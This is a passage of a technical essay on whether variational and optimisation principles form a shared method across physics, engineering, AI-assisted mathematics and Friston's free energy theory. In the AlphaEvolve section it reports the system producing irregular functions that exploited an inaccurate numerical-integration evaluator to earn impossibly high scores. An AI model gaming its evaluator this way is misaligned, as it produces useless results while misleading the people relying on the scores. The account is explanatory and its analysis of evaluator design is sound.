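Galley doubles the variables for a different reason. The ordinary action principle fixes the end point, which a forecaster does not know. Galley uses two copies of the motion, x₁ and x₂, that start together and have to meet at the end, at a place that nobody needs to specify. The action is

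S = ∫ [L(x₁) − L(x₂) + K] dt

where K links the copies and stands for friction. After varying the paths, one sets x₁ and x₂ equal. For drag proportional to velocity, K is −α(x₁ − x₂)(v₁ + v₂)/2, and varying the gap between the copies gives mx″ = −αx′. *Quantization of nonlinear non-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) points out that Bateman's Lagrangian already has the form that Galley's method calls for.

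In the drag example, Galley chose K to give a force that was already known, but K can also be derived from a model of the surroundings. Galley considers an oscillator connected to others that an observer does not track. If we solve for the hidden oscillators and substitute the result into the ordinary action, the visible oscillator's acceleration wrongly depends on its own future, and the oscillator loses no energy overall. When the action uses doubled copies, the acceleration depends only on the past. With enough hidden oscillators, and suitable frequencies and couplings, the result is ordinary friction. The action then helps explain the friction, but only because someone has described the surroundings in detail.

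The scheme is very broad. *The principle of stationary nonconservative action for classical mechanics and field theories* (2014) extends it to fields, and *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (2025) adds a test, similar to the Helmholtz conditions, that separates the conservative part of a doubled Lagrangian from the rest. However, Taha and Anand find such formulations elegant but consider their practical value untested. In quantum physics, early repairs of this general kind fell short. *On the Lagrangian description of dissipative systems* (2017) cites a 1981 review, with 563 references, that found no fully satisfactory quantum theory among the approaches to dissipation then available.

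### Minimum principles for fluids

Recent work on fluids starts from a principle that Carl Friedrich Gauss published in 1829. At each instant, a system's real acceleration is the one allowed by its constraints that is closest to its free acceleration, the acceleration it would have without those constraints. Closeness is measured by squared differences weighted by mass. For example, a bead on a frictionless ramp at 30 degrees would accelerate straight down at 10 metres per second squared if the ramp were not there. The squared difference between this and an acceleration a along the ramp is a² − 10a + 100, which is smallest at a = 5, the value Newton's laws also give. The principle also works with friction, which is included in the free acceleration.

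In an incompressible fluid, pressure does the job of the ramp, since it stops the fluid from piling up anywhere. Taha (2026), in *On the Mathematical Analysis and Physical Implications of the Principle of Minimum Pressure Gradient*, proved that a smooth incompressible flow obeys the Navier–Stokes equations if and only if, at every instant, its rate of change uₜ minimises

A = ½∫ ρ|uₜ + (u·∇)u − ν∇²u|² dx

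Here u is the velocity, ρ the density and ν the viscosity. The comparison covers only changes that keep the fluid incompressible. The minimum value of A measures the total pressure force. This result is compatible with Millikan's theorem because Taha varies only the velocity's rate of change and keeps the present velocity fixed. Varying the velocity as well would not give the Navier–Stokes equations.

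So Branwen could answer the reply by saying that a river's flow does minimise something. But the terms between the bars are the Navier–Stokes equations with the pressure left out, so anyone who can write down A already knows the physics. The principle also doesn't avoid step-by-step simulation, because each minimisation gives only the next small change in the flow. The minimum can even rise from one instant to the next. Taha stresses that the principle is "not teleological", because it doesn't refer to a final state.

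Taha also suggests that the principle may be a causal mechanism, so that a flow separates from a curved surface at a certain point because separating anywhere else would need more pressure force. The proof does not establish this, because the two descriptions are equivalent. It would be just as reasonable to say that the pressure force is smallest because the flow obeys the Navier–Stokes equations.

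The new form may still help with calculation. Simulations usually solve a separate equation for the pressure at every time step, which takes more computation than any other part of simulating turbulence. Taha and Anand show that, when the fluid is represented on a grid, the minimisation becomes a convex quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a single minimum and efficient solution methods. They also derive a formula for the minimum that avoids solving the pressure equation, and demonstrate it on fluid in a box with a sliding lid.

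The principle has also helped choose between solutions. The equations for a fluid without viscosity allow a family of steady flows around an obstacle. According to *On the Separating Flow Behind a Cylinder* (2025), minimising the pressure force picked out the flow expected in the limit of very low viscosity in two such problems, without a model of the thin layer of fluid next to the surface. Taha's theorem covers only changes from one instant to the next, so this result goes beyond it, and Taha presents some of the links with stability and low viscosity as conjectures.

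A functional built from a known equation is easy to over-interpret. Farooq (2026), in *A Variational Principle for the Vorticity Equation*, applies Gauss's approach to vorticity, the local spin of a fluid, and concludes that the flow minimises the gradient of helicity, which is the velocity multiplied by the component of the vorticity along it. But Farooq's starting expression is the vorticity equation with the helicity gradient subtracted. Under the same boundary conditions, subtracting the gradient of almost any other smooth function would give the same vorticity equation, and the flow would then appear to minimise that function's gradient instead. The paper also gives a second functional that leads to the same equation.

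### Minimising the squared error

There is a way to give any equation a minimum principle. If N(x) = 0 is the law, take the functional

S = ½∫ N(x)² dt

This is never negative and is zero for a motion that obeys the law. *Intrinsic variational structure of higher-derivative formulations of classical mechanics* (Sanders, 2023) uses this quantity to derive a minimum principle for any mechanical system, with or without friction.

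For v′ = −v, the functional is ½∫(v′ + v)² dt, and its Euler–Lagrange equation is v″ = v. Its solutions include the right one, exp(−t), but also exp(t), which grows without limit. To exclude the growing solution, one has to set the starting slope to v′(0) = −v(0), which is the original law again. If v starts at 1 and the slope is slightly wrong, at −0.99 instead of −1, then after 10 units of time v is about 110, when it should be about 0.00005.

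The damped oscillator has the same problem. Sanders derives a fourth-order equation for it in which the friction appears only as a square. Reversing the sign of the friction leaves the equation unchanged, so the same equation describes both an oscillation that dies away and one that grows. Two extra starting conditions are needed to tell them apart. Sanders reports that the method also gives a faster way to compute the resonant frequencies of damped systems. Sanders and colleagues apply the same method to the Navier–Stokes equations, and present the result as a mathematically equivalent problem of higher order, not as a way around Millikan's theorem.

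The squared-error functional provides no evidence that nature shares one method, because it works just as well for false laws. The law v′ = +v, under which friction would speed things up, leads to the same equation, v″ = v, as the friction law v′ = −v. Since such a functional exists for every conceivable law, it gives no reason to expect one law over another. Writing it down also requires already knowing N, so a neural network would need to have learned a river's equations before it could compute the squared error of the river's motion.

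An ordinary potential energy is different, because it rules out some force laws. Suppose a system has ten coordinates, and the force on each depends linearly on the displacements of all ten. Describing these forces generally takes 100 numbers, one for the effect of each coordinate on each force. If the forces come from a potential, the effect of coordinate 3 on force 7 must equal the effect of coordinate 7 on force 3, and likewise for every other pair, so only 55 of the numbers are independent. Someone who knows in advance that a potential exists therefore has less to learn from data.

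### Branwen's river

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the water in detail, but Branwen's map-reader wants to predict only the river's course. A stream that runs into a hollow can miss much lower ground nearby. Once the hollow is full, the water spills over the lowest part of the rim, wherever that leads. If evaporation keeps up with the inflow, the water never spills. The Bear River, in the western United States, ends this way in the Great Salt Lake, about 1,280 metres above sea level.

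Branwen doesn't give a quantity for ranking whole courses the water could take, and a simple forecast doesn't need one. Mapping software commonly fills in the hollows, then sends the water from each grid square to the neighbour with the steepest drop. This takes only a few comparisons per square, so a global method would save little computation.

Hydrologists do have a theory in which a river system minimises a global quantity, but it addresses a different question, which is how the basin gets its branching pattern. In 1992 Ignacio Rodríguez-Iturbe, Andrea Rinaldo and colleagues proposed that this pattern, which erosion carves over a very long time, is close to one that minimises the total energy lost by the flowing water. The loss in a channel is proportional to its flow Q times its drop in height. In real rivers the slope falls roughly as 1/√Q, so the loss is roughly proportional to √Q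 times the channel's length. Two separate streams with one unit of flow each therefore lose 2 units of energy per metre in total, while a single channel carrying both flows loses √2, or about 1.4. Because joining streams reduces the loss, networks that minimise the total look like trees.

These are called optimal channel networks, and they reproduce many of the branching statistics of real rivers. Branwen's map-reader could not use the theory to predict where water will go on existing ground, because the theory predicts the shape of the ground itself. To apply it, hydrologists have to supply the area to drain, the outlet and the relation between slope and flow. They usually search for a network by redirecting one channel at a time and keeping changes that lower the total. The networks that match real basins best are typically local minima found by this search. The network with the lowest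 possible total fits less well, probably because erosion, like this search, reshapes a landscape through small local changes.

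## Optimisation in engineering and who sets up the problem

Hydrologists have to set up the problem before a computer can search for an optimal river network, and engineers divide their work in a similar way. Someone first formulates the problem as variables, constraints and an objective. A program called a solver then looks for the best allowed values, and someone checks the result. Solvers are the nearest thing engineers have to a shared method, because the same solver can plan a factory's output or a lorry's route once the problem is in the right form.

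### A small linear programme

Suppose a workshop makes x batches of doors and y batches of windows a week. A batch of doors earns 3 units of profit and a batch of windows earns 5. The workshop can get frames for 4 batches of doors and glass for 6 batches of windows. It has 18 hours of assembly time, and a batch of doors takes 3 hours and a batch of windows 2. The formulation is

maximise 3x + 5y

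with x ≤ 4, y ≤ 6, 3x + 2y ≤ 18, and neither x nor y below zero.

This is a linear programme, because the objective and the constraints only multiply variables by constants and add them up. The allowed plans fill a five-sided region, and the best plan is always at a corner or tied with one. The profits at the corners are 0 at (0, 0), 12 at (4, 0), 27 at (4, 3), 36 at (2, 6) and 30 at (0, 6), so the workshop should make 2 batches of doors and 6 of windows.

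Listing every corner is impractical for larger problems, since 50 variables, each with an upper and a lower limit, can produce about 10¹⁵ corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from a corner to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. In the two-variable example, it could go from (0, 0) to (0, 6) to (2, 6) and stop.

Checking the answer takes one line. Add the assembly limit to 3 times the glass limit:

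(3x + 2y) + 3y ≤ 18 + 3 × 6

The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 36. The multipliers in this proof, 1 for assembly and 3 for glass, are also prices. One more hour of assembly would raise the best profit by 1, glass for one more batch would raise it by 3, and more frames would not raise it at all.

The proof covers only the problem as written. Suppose the workshop has promised a customer 3 batches of doors, and whoever wrote the model forgot this. Adding x ≥ 3 changes the best plan to 3 batches of doors and 4.5 of windows, with a profit of 31.5. If the workshop also can't sell part of a batch, the best plan is 3 batches of doors and 4 of windows, with a profit of 29. If there was no promise, but the glass limit should have been 9 instead of 6, the workshop should make no doors and earn 45 from windows. A solver gives a provably best answer to each version, but its calculation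 doesn't show which version describes the workshop.

### Why convex problems are easier

A set of options is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A function is convex if its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line that joins them. When the set of options and the function to be minimised are both convex, an option that no small change can improve is the best in the set. If a better option existed, a small step straight towards it would stay inside the set and lower the function's value.

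A solver for a convex problem can therefore keep going downhill without the risk of stopping in the wrong valley. Linear programmes are convex, but the function x⁴ − 4x² + x is not, because it has two valleys. A search that starts at x = 1 and goes downhill stops at x = 1.35, where the function's value is −2.6. The lower valley is at x = −1.47, where the value is −5.4, but the search can't detect it from the slope near 1.35. A program can try many starting points when there is only one variable, but trying ten values for each of 100 variables would take 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

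Whole-number rules also make a problem non-convex, because they allow 3 or 4 batches but not 3.5. Solvers often handle this with branch and bound, which solves a series of convex problems. For the workshop that has promised 3 batches of doors, ignoring the whole-number rule gave 4.5 batches of windows and a profit of 31.5. The solver splits the plans into two groups. Those with at least 5 batches of windows need more assembly time than the workshop has. Those with at most 4 earn at most 30, with 3⅓ batches of doors, so the solver splits them again and finds a profit of 29 with 3 batches of doors and 27 with 4. This proves that 29 is the best possible profit.

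Discarding whole branches often works well, even on large problems. In bad cases, though, the number of branches can double with each new variable. Whether any method could always avoid such growth depends on the P versus NP question, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described as still open in December 2026.

The same distinction applies to functionals. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* notes that when a functional is suitably convex, it is easy to prove that exactly one best path exists. The action for a 6-second swing of a mass on a spring is not convex, so a search for its lowest value would never finish.

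### Crews, wings and spacecraft

Airlines schedule crews with whole-number models, in which each variable is 1 if a crew flies a particular sequence of flights and 0 if not. The constraints require every flight to have a crew and working hours to stay within legal limits. Continental Airlines estimated that a program for reassigning crews after major disruptions saved it about $40 million in 2001.

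In 2017, Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark divided the inside of an aeroplane wing into more than a billion small blocks and optimised how much material to put in each. They estimated that their design was 2 to 5% lighter than existing wings, which would save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel a year per aircraft. The problem is not convex, so they had no proof that the design was the best possible. They optimised for stiffness and did not include the cost of manufacturing such an intricate wing in the objective.

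Trajectory control has produced some of the clearest savings. In March 2007 the International Space Station turned through 180 degrees in under three hours without using propellant, which saved about $1 million. A direct turn would have overloaded the station's gyroscopes and required thrusters. Engineers instead used optimisation to find an indirect path, along which gravity and air drag helped turn the station.

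A better formulation can also turn a hard problem into an easy one. A landing rocket's engine may be unable to run below, say, 30% of full thrust. Half thrust to the left and half thrust to the right are both allowed, but their average, zero thrust, is not, so the allowed set is not convex. In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen rewrote the landing problem as a convex one whose solution still obeys the original thrust limits. An onboard computer can solve this version reliably during the descent.

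These successes support the idea that optimisation is useful in many fields. The problems share a form, but no single procedure solves them all. Gradient methods worked for designing the wing and branch and bound for scheduling crews, but neither would work for the other problem. Statisticians use further techniques for variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one.

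### Optimal control

In an appendix, *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* argues that optimal control (choosing actions over time to minimise a total penalty) can't be written as an ordinary variational problem. If that were right, it would weaken the link Branwen draws between predicting physical systems and thinking like an agent.

Let x(t) be the state of a system and u(t) the control. The system obeys x′ = f(x, u), and the controller wants to minimise

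J = ∫ L(x, u) dt

where L is now the cost per second. The reply varies u alone, which gives ∂L/∂u = 0, and correctly points out that this is the wrong condition. It ignores the effect of today's control on tomorrow's state.

A drone is 1 metre from the spot where it should hover. Its distance from the spot is x and its velocity is u, so x′ = u. The cost function L = ½(x² + u²) penalises both distance and speed. The condition ∂L/∂u = 0 gives u = 0, so the drone stays where it is, at a total cost of 1 over 2 seconds.

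The standard remedy is to treat the dynamics as a constraint and add a multiplier λ(t) for every moment:

J* = ∫ [L(x, u) + λ·(f(x, u) − x′)] dt

The added term is zero for any motion that the system can really perform, so J* and J agree on all such motions. But x, u and λ can now vary independently. Varying λ gives back the dynamics, x′ = f. Varying u gives

∂L/∂u + λ·∂f/∂u = 0

Varying x, with the same integration by parts as in mechanics, gives

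λ′ = −∂L/∂x − λ·∂f/∂x

with λ = 0 at the end if the final state is free.

For the drone, these become u = −λ and λ′ = −x, so x″ = x. The drone sets off towards the spot at 0.96 metres a second, slows down, and is 0.27 metres away after 2 seconds. The total cost is 0.48, less than half the cost of staying put.

The multiplier λ has the same meaning here as in the workshop. It is the amount by which the remaining cost would rise for each extra metre of distance at that moment. λ therefore supplies the information about a choice's long-term effects that, according to the reply, the functional leaves out.

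So the reply's claim is wrong for smooth problems with no limits on the control, which are ordinary variational problems with an extra variable. The method also works with friction, because the dynamics don't need a variational principle of their own. The imaginary second oscillator that Bateman added to the damped oscillator is a multiplier of this kind, apart from its sign and some terms that depend only on the ends of the motion.

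The reply is stronger when controls have limits. Suppose a car has to travel 100 metres and stop in the shortest possible time, and can speed up or brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should accelerate as hard as possible for 5 seconds, then brake as hard as possible for 5 seconds. The control is always at one of its limits, so the best choice can't be found by setting a derivative to zero. In the 1950s, Lev Pontryagin and colleagues kept λ but replaced the derivative condition with a rule to pick the best allowed control at each moment.

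The reply also calls the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation the correct one for control. That equation gives the minimum of the objective over the remaining time from every possible state, whereas the multiplier method gives a single path from a single start. The equation is more useful if a gust might blow the drone off course, but it is often far harder to solve. With ten grid points for each of 12 state variables, there are 10¹² states to cover. The two methods agree along that single path. For the drone, the minimum over the remaining time is ½·tanh(2 − t)·x², and its slope in x at the start is 0.96, which equals λ there.

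Control still differs from prediction in a way that matters for the argument about agency. A forecaster can step a ball's motion forward from the present, but the equation for λ has its condition at the final time, so the action now depends on later costs. Someone has to do that calculation, but it need not be the controller. Once an engineer has worked out that the drone should fly at u = −tanh(2 − t)·x, the drone's computer can apply the formula without optimising anything.

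### The formulation objection

The reply's strongest point is that even when a system has a variational principle, finding it usually requires knowing by other means how the system works. This holds regardless of which systems have such a principle. The reply calls the details "ad hoc, bespoke", but concedes that assuming a system to be variational might save a little effort.

Engineering practice largely supports this. The simplex method could not determine whether the workshop had promised 3 batches of doors. Two people made the landing problem reliably solvable by seeing how to rewrite it. If most of the knowledge goes into filling in what Branwen calls "the system and quantity", a network with one shared procedure would still need separate, detailed knowledge of each kind of system.

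But solvers are valuable too. Engineers spent decades improving them, and each improvement helped every field that could state its problems in the right form. The objection therefore limits how much of intelligence a shared method could account for, but it doesn't show that a capable system would lack one. It also depends on formulation having to come from outside the method. If AI can now both formulate and solve problems, the objection is less about what machines can do than about where their knowledge lies.

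### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to improve computer programs. The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. The language model rewrites some of the best-scoring programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and found a better one in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. For one problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars in language-model use.

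One of the problems was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere, all touching it. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593. The mathematicians had first turned the question into a score. They fixed the number of spheres, placed each one against the central sphere, and added a penalty for each overlap that grew with its size. A total penalty of zero meant a valid arrangement. The search could then move towards arrangements with less overlap, which it could not have done if each arrangement were only marked valid or invalid.

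| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | A penalty for overlaps |
| Lowest peak of a non-negative function convolved with itself (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | A description of a Newton-type search method |
| Smallest sets whose differences cover 1 to n, as size squared over n (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Code for a known construction, Singer difference sets |
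| Elementary lower bound on the density of primes (higher is better) | 0.9926 | 0.938 | A score, with the problem's identity withheld |

On the difference-set problem, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the mathematicians gave it the code for Singer sets. In another case, it found a better construction after being told only that one was possible. Georgiev and colleagues report that it always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem.

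In the first problem the team tried, a poor evaluator led to useless answers. The score depended on numerical integration, and AlphaEvolve produced wildly irregular functions on which the integration was inaccurate, so the scores were impossibly high. The team concluded that it should have allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, which changes the formulation rather than the search.

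People sometimes learn from a search something they had missed when they set up the problem. The mathematicians thought they knew exactly which values of two constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. But it could not rule out some of the values they expected it to. When they looked at the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions, that the roots add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

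AlphaEvolve also bears on whether one method replaces special tricks, because its general method was useful mainly for generating specialised ones. Its outer loop is the same for every problem, but in the mode the team used most, the loop produces search programs tailored to the problem, and often different ones for different stages. Some make large improvements to a rough starting point, and others refine a nearly optimal answer. The final result often comes from a chain of these heuristics. There was some sharing between problems, as working on related cases together, such as packings with different numbers of points, improved the results.

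AlphaEvolve's failures are harder to interpret. It found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs, but those conjectures may be true. It looks for examples with good scores, so it can't prove that no better example exists. It also did worse when the score was not smooth. Georgiev and colleagues thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a genuinely new idea.

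*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from a newer system, OpenAI's internal Astra model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. Questions like these have no obvious numerical score to improve. AlphaEvolve's dependence on an evaluator therefore comes from its design, and many capable systems don't share it.

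### Turning word problems into models

Researchers also test whether language models can turn a description into a formulation, as the workshop owner must. The model usually reads a problem in words and writes a program for a standard solver. *OPT-Engine* (2026) contrasts this with prompting the model to reason directly to the answer.

Early systems could already handle most simple cases. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) cites a 2023 system that got 86.67% of problems right on an extended version of NL4Opt, a set of elementary linear programmes from a 2022 competition.

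Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, split the task in two. Modelling means choosing the variables, constraints and objective, such as recognising that "whole-batch only" calls for a whole-number variable. Binding means putting every number from the description in the right place. Their test has 12 kinds of problem, some with more than 1,000 variables. An answer counts as correct only if the program runs and its result is within one part in ten thousand of the known best value.

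OpenAI's GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-Nano, solved all the small transport problems. GPT-5 solved 90% of the larger ones and GPT-5-Nano solved 32%. Across three kinds of problem, larger data sets lowered GPT-5's average score from 83% to 68% and GPT-5-Nano's from 72% to 11%. The larger problems had the same structure as the smaller ones, so the added difficulty lay in copying the numbers correctly.

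Much of this is a clerical problem that tools can fix. When Gao and colleagues put the correct numbers in a separate file for the program to read, accuracy on the affected problems rose by 12 to 27 percentage points. GPT-5 reached 95.8% when it also had up to three rounds of correction. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had extracted the data for the models.

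Letting a model run its program and revise it also helps. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, tested 11 versions of the open-weight Qwen model on 2,634 problems. Revising the code after running it improved the average accuracy of every version, by up to 49 percentage points, without further training. The largest version had 27 billion parameters, so the result covers only fairly small models.

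Some of the tests require knowledge that the problem description leaves out. In the staffing problems of Gao and colleagues, a language model must use queueing theory to work out how many staff will keep waiting times down. GPT-5, which is now well behind the best models, solved 80% of the smaller problems. This is direct evidence against the view that people always have to supply the knowledge in a formulation. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests a related skill, deriving or predicting an optimisation model's parameters from data.

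The tests still leave out much of what a good formulator does. For MIPLIB-NL, experts started from real industrial models with a thousand to a million variables and wrote descriptions of them. *OptSkills* (2026) explains that each of the 223 descriptions corresponds to one original model. Someone had therefore already decided what each problem should include. A test built this way can't show whether a language model would have asked the workshop's owner about promises to customers.

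Reference answers may also be unreliable. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses cleaned versions of several tests. These keep 214 of NL4Opt's 289 test problems and only 42 of the 100 in IndustryOR, a set of real industrial cases. Tests are usually cleaned to remove problems with errors or ambiguities. If that was the reason here, some published scores partly measure how well a model reproduces mistakes in the reference answers.

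### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

In 2026, two researchers using an AI model broke a record for the rank of elliptic curves, which mathematicians had raised with a specialised technique. An elliptic curve has the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few starting points can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent starting points, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high it can be across all curves.

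This is easy to state as an optimisation problem, in which we choose A and B to make the rank as large as possible, but trying values at random would not work because curves of high rank are extremely rare and ranks are difficult to compute. In 2006 Noam Elkies reached rank 28 by searching on a K3 surface, a two-dimensional shape that he could slice into elliptic curves. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve* (2024) describes how Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun used the same surface to reach rank 29. The slices in their search had 17 independent points in general. They picked out promising slices, looked for extra points on each, and found one with 12 more independent points.

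Two years later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a cryptographer, used an internal version of the company's Claude model to find curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31. The entries for *curve #273* and *curve #302* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard date from 20 and 23 August 2026. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that the prompt was relatively simple, but that both users knew the field well. Their expertise makes it hard to separate their contribution from the model's.

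Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back in October with a curve of rank at least 32. Andrej Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points on it, so other mathematicians can check the result without repeating the search. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the rank is exactly 32 if two widely believed conjectures hold.

The searches for ranks 28 and 29 used the K3 surface to formulate the problem, replacing a hopeless search over all elliptic curves with a manageable one over slices that start at a high rank. Bischoff does not say which technique Claude used, so we can't tell from the curves of rank 30 and 31 whether a capable general model would rely on one general method or on a technique designed for the problem.

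## Free energy in statistics and in theories of the brain

Variational inference is a statistical method that uses optimisation to work out what to believe. It replaces a probability calculation that is too long to carry out with a search for the lowest value of a quantity called variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that brains, and perhaps all systems that persist, minimise this quantity. If brains work this way, evolution has already produced a shared method, and a learning machine might develop it too.

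### Wet grass

Someone sees wet grass in the morning and wants to know whether it rained. Suppose it rains on 30% of nights, and the chance of wet grass is 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. Let x be the observation, wet grass, and z the unknown cause. The joint probability p(x, z) is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for rain and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for no rain. Adding these gives p(x) = 0.41, the overall chance of wet grass. The posterior, the probability of rain given wet grass, is 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66.

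The sum that gives p(x) is easy here because it has two terms. With 50 yes-or-no unknowns it would have about 10¹⁵, and with continuous unknowns it becomes an integral that usually has no formula. Variational inference avoids it by choosing a trial distribution q(z) and calculating

F(q) = average under q of [log q(z) − log p(x, z)]

This is the variational free energy, with natural logarithms. Since p(x, z) = p(z|x)·p(x), it can also be written as

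F(q) = average under q of log[q(z)/p(z|x)] − log p(x)

The average on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the true posterior. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are the same. Because log p(x) does not depend on q, changing q to lower F always reduces this divergence.

A guess of q = 0.5 for rain gives F = ½·log(0.5/0.27) + ½·log(0.5/0.14) = 0.945. F is lowest at q = 0.66, where it equals −log 0.41 = 0.892. As with the energy estimates for the particle in a box, the guess with the lower value is better, so someone who can't calculate the exact answer can still compare guesses.

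*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) also splits F into complexity, which is how far q moves from the prior, and inaccuracy, which is how badly q accounts for the observation. Leaving the belief at 0.3 gives zero complexity and an inaccuracy of 1.158. Jumping to certainty about rain lowers the inaccuracy to 0.105 but raises the complexity to 1.204. The sum of the two is lowest when q is the posterior.

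Machine-learning researchers usually maximise −F, which they call the evidence lower bound. They do this to sort documents by topic and to train some image generators, and neuroscientists do it to analyse brain scans. Unlike the action in mechanics, F is always bounded below, by −log p(x).

### When q is too simple

Variational inference reduces computation mainly by restricting q. A common restriction is to treat the unknowns as independent, so that q needs only 50 numbers to describe 50 yes-or-no unknowns.

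This can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that either rain or a sprinkler wet the grass, that the two are equally likely, and that a sensor stops the sprinkler when it rains. If q makes the two independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives 0.25 to both and 0.25 to neither. Those cases have zero probability under the posterior, so F is infinite. The best independent q puts all its probability either on rain with the sprinkler off or on the sprinkler with no rain, and F is then 0.69 above the minimum for an unrestricted q. The posterior is split evenly between these two cases, but the approximation gives one of them a probability of 1, and which one depends on where the search starts.

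The problem is milder for continuous unknowns. If two unknowns have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.9, the best independent q gives each less than half its correct spread. Statisticians can use a richer family for q, but the calculation takes longer. They also have to supply the model p(x, z), just as engineers have to supply a formulation.

### From brains to everything that persists

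A brain receives signals x from causes z that it can't observe directly. Friston proposes that neural activity encodes q and that the brain lowers F through perception, which changes q to fit the signals, and through action, which changes the signals to fit the model. An animal whose model gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37 °C can respond to a reading of 35 °C by updating its belief about how cold it is, or by shivering until the reading rises. Friston calls this active inference.

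In active inference, a goal is something the model expects, so prediction and the pursuit of goals share an objective. This resembles Branwen's suggestion that the same reasoning could serve for planets and for agents, but here the goal comes from the model. Critics object that an animal minimising surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room, and defenders reply that an animal that expects food and company would find the room surprising. The reply works, but it means the animal's expectations must explain most of its behaviour.

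The free energy principle extends the idea to anything that persists. It starts with a system that moves partly at random but keeps returning to the same range of states. If p is the long-run fraction of time the system spends in a state, that state's surprisal, −log p, is low for common states and high for rare ones. Friston and colleagues show that the system's average motion has one part that reduces surprisal and another that circulates among equally probable states.

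Even a bead on a spring in water can be described as reducing its surprisal. Molecules knock the bead about and the spring pulls it back, so it spends most of its time near the middle. Surprisal is therefore lowest in the middle, and the spring pulls the bead towards lower surprisal. This is true only because surprisal was defined by where the bead tends to be.

Friston connects surprisal to beliefs by dividing the world into internal states, external states and a Markov blanket between them. Once the state of the blanket is known, internal states carry no further information about external ones. In a cell, the blanket is roughly the membrane and the filaments beneath it. Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a range of likely external states, so the average internal state can represent a belief about what is outside. When that average changes in a way that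 lowers surprisal, the change looks like an update to the belief.

### The dispute over the mathematics

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found errors in Friston's 2013 version of this argument. Different papers had defined the blanket in two ways. One definition requires that internal and external states never influence each other directly. The other requires them to be statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. Biehl and colleagues showed with examples that a system can meet either definition without meeting the other.

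Memory is one reason the definitions are not equivalent. Someone indoors may learn about the weather only through a window. But what they remember from an hour ago can help predict the weather outside, even for someone who knows exactly what the window shows now.

Biehl and colleagues also proved by counterexample that the central lemma, taken at face value, is false. The original argument was that q equals the true posterior because the gap between them stops changing, but the gap could be constant but not zero.

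Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They said it applies only to systems that meet both definitions and lack certain circulating flows, a restriction that early papers had not made explicit. They also argued that the size of the gap doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, since adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, but they conceded that nothing guarantees the gap is constant. Defining q as the true posterior avoids the problem, but they acknowledge that one then can't specify what form the beliefs take.

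In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked whether the principle's conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. The conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and they required a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

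Aguilera and colleagues also objected to a step that treats the average motion of all systems with the same blanket state as if it were the motion of the average system. The two differ even in linear systems, because the step discards each system's history. Aguilera and colleagues compared the step to saying that the animals in a population maximise their fitness on average, which reveals little about what one animal will do next.

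Friston's collaborators Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that the equations had been ambiguous but said that the critique misread how surprisal and free energy are related. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) found the derivations largely correct and proposed restating the principle in terms of whole paths instead of momentary states. Friston has since used such a version, in which the internal paths of least action minimise free energy. This version addresses the complaint about lost history more directly.

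In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that treating a Markov blanket as a physical boundary takes extra philosophical premises that don't follow from the mathematics. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning about diagrams of probabilities. Suppose a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket around "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because ruling it out makes movement a more likely cause of the alarm, even though the surge doesn't touch whatever moved. A blanket of this kind therefore need not be a physical boundary.

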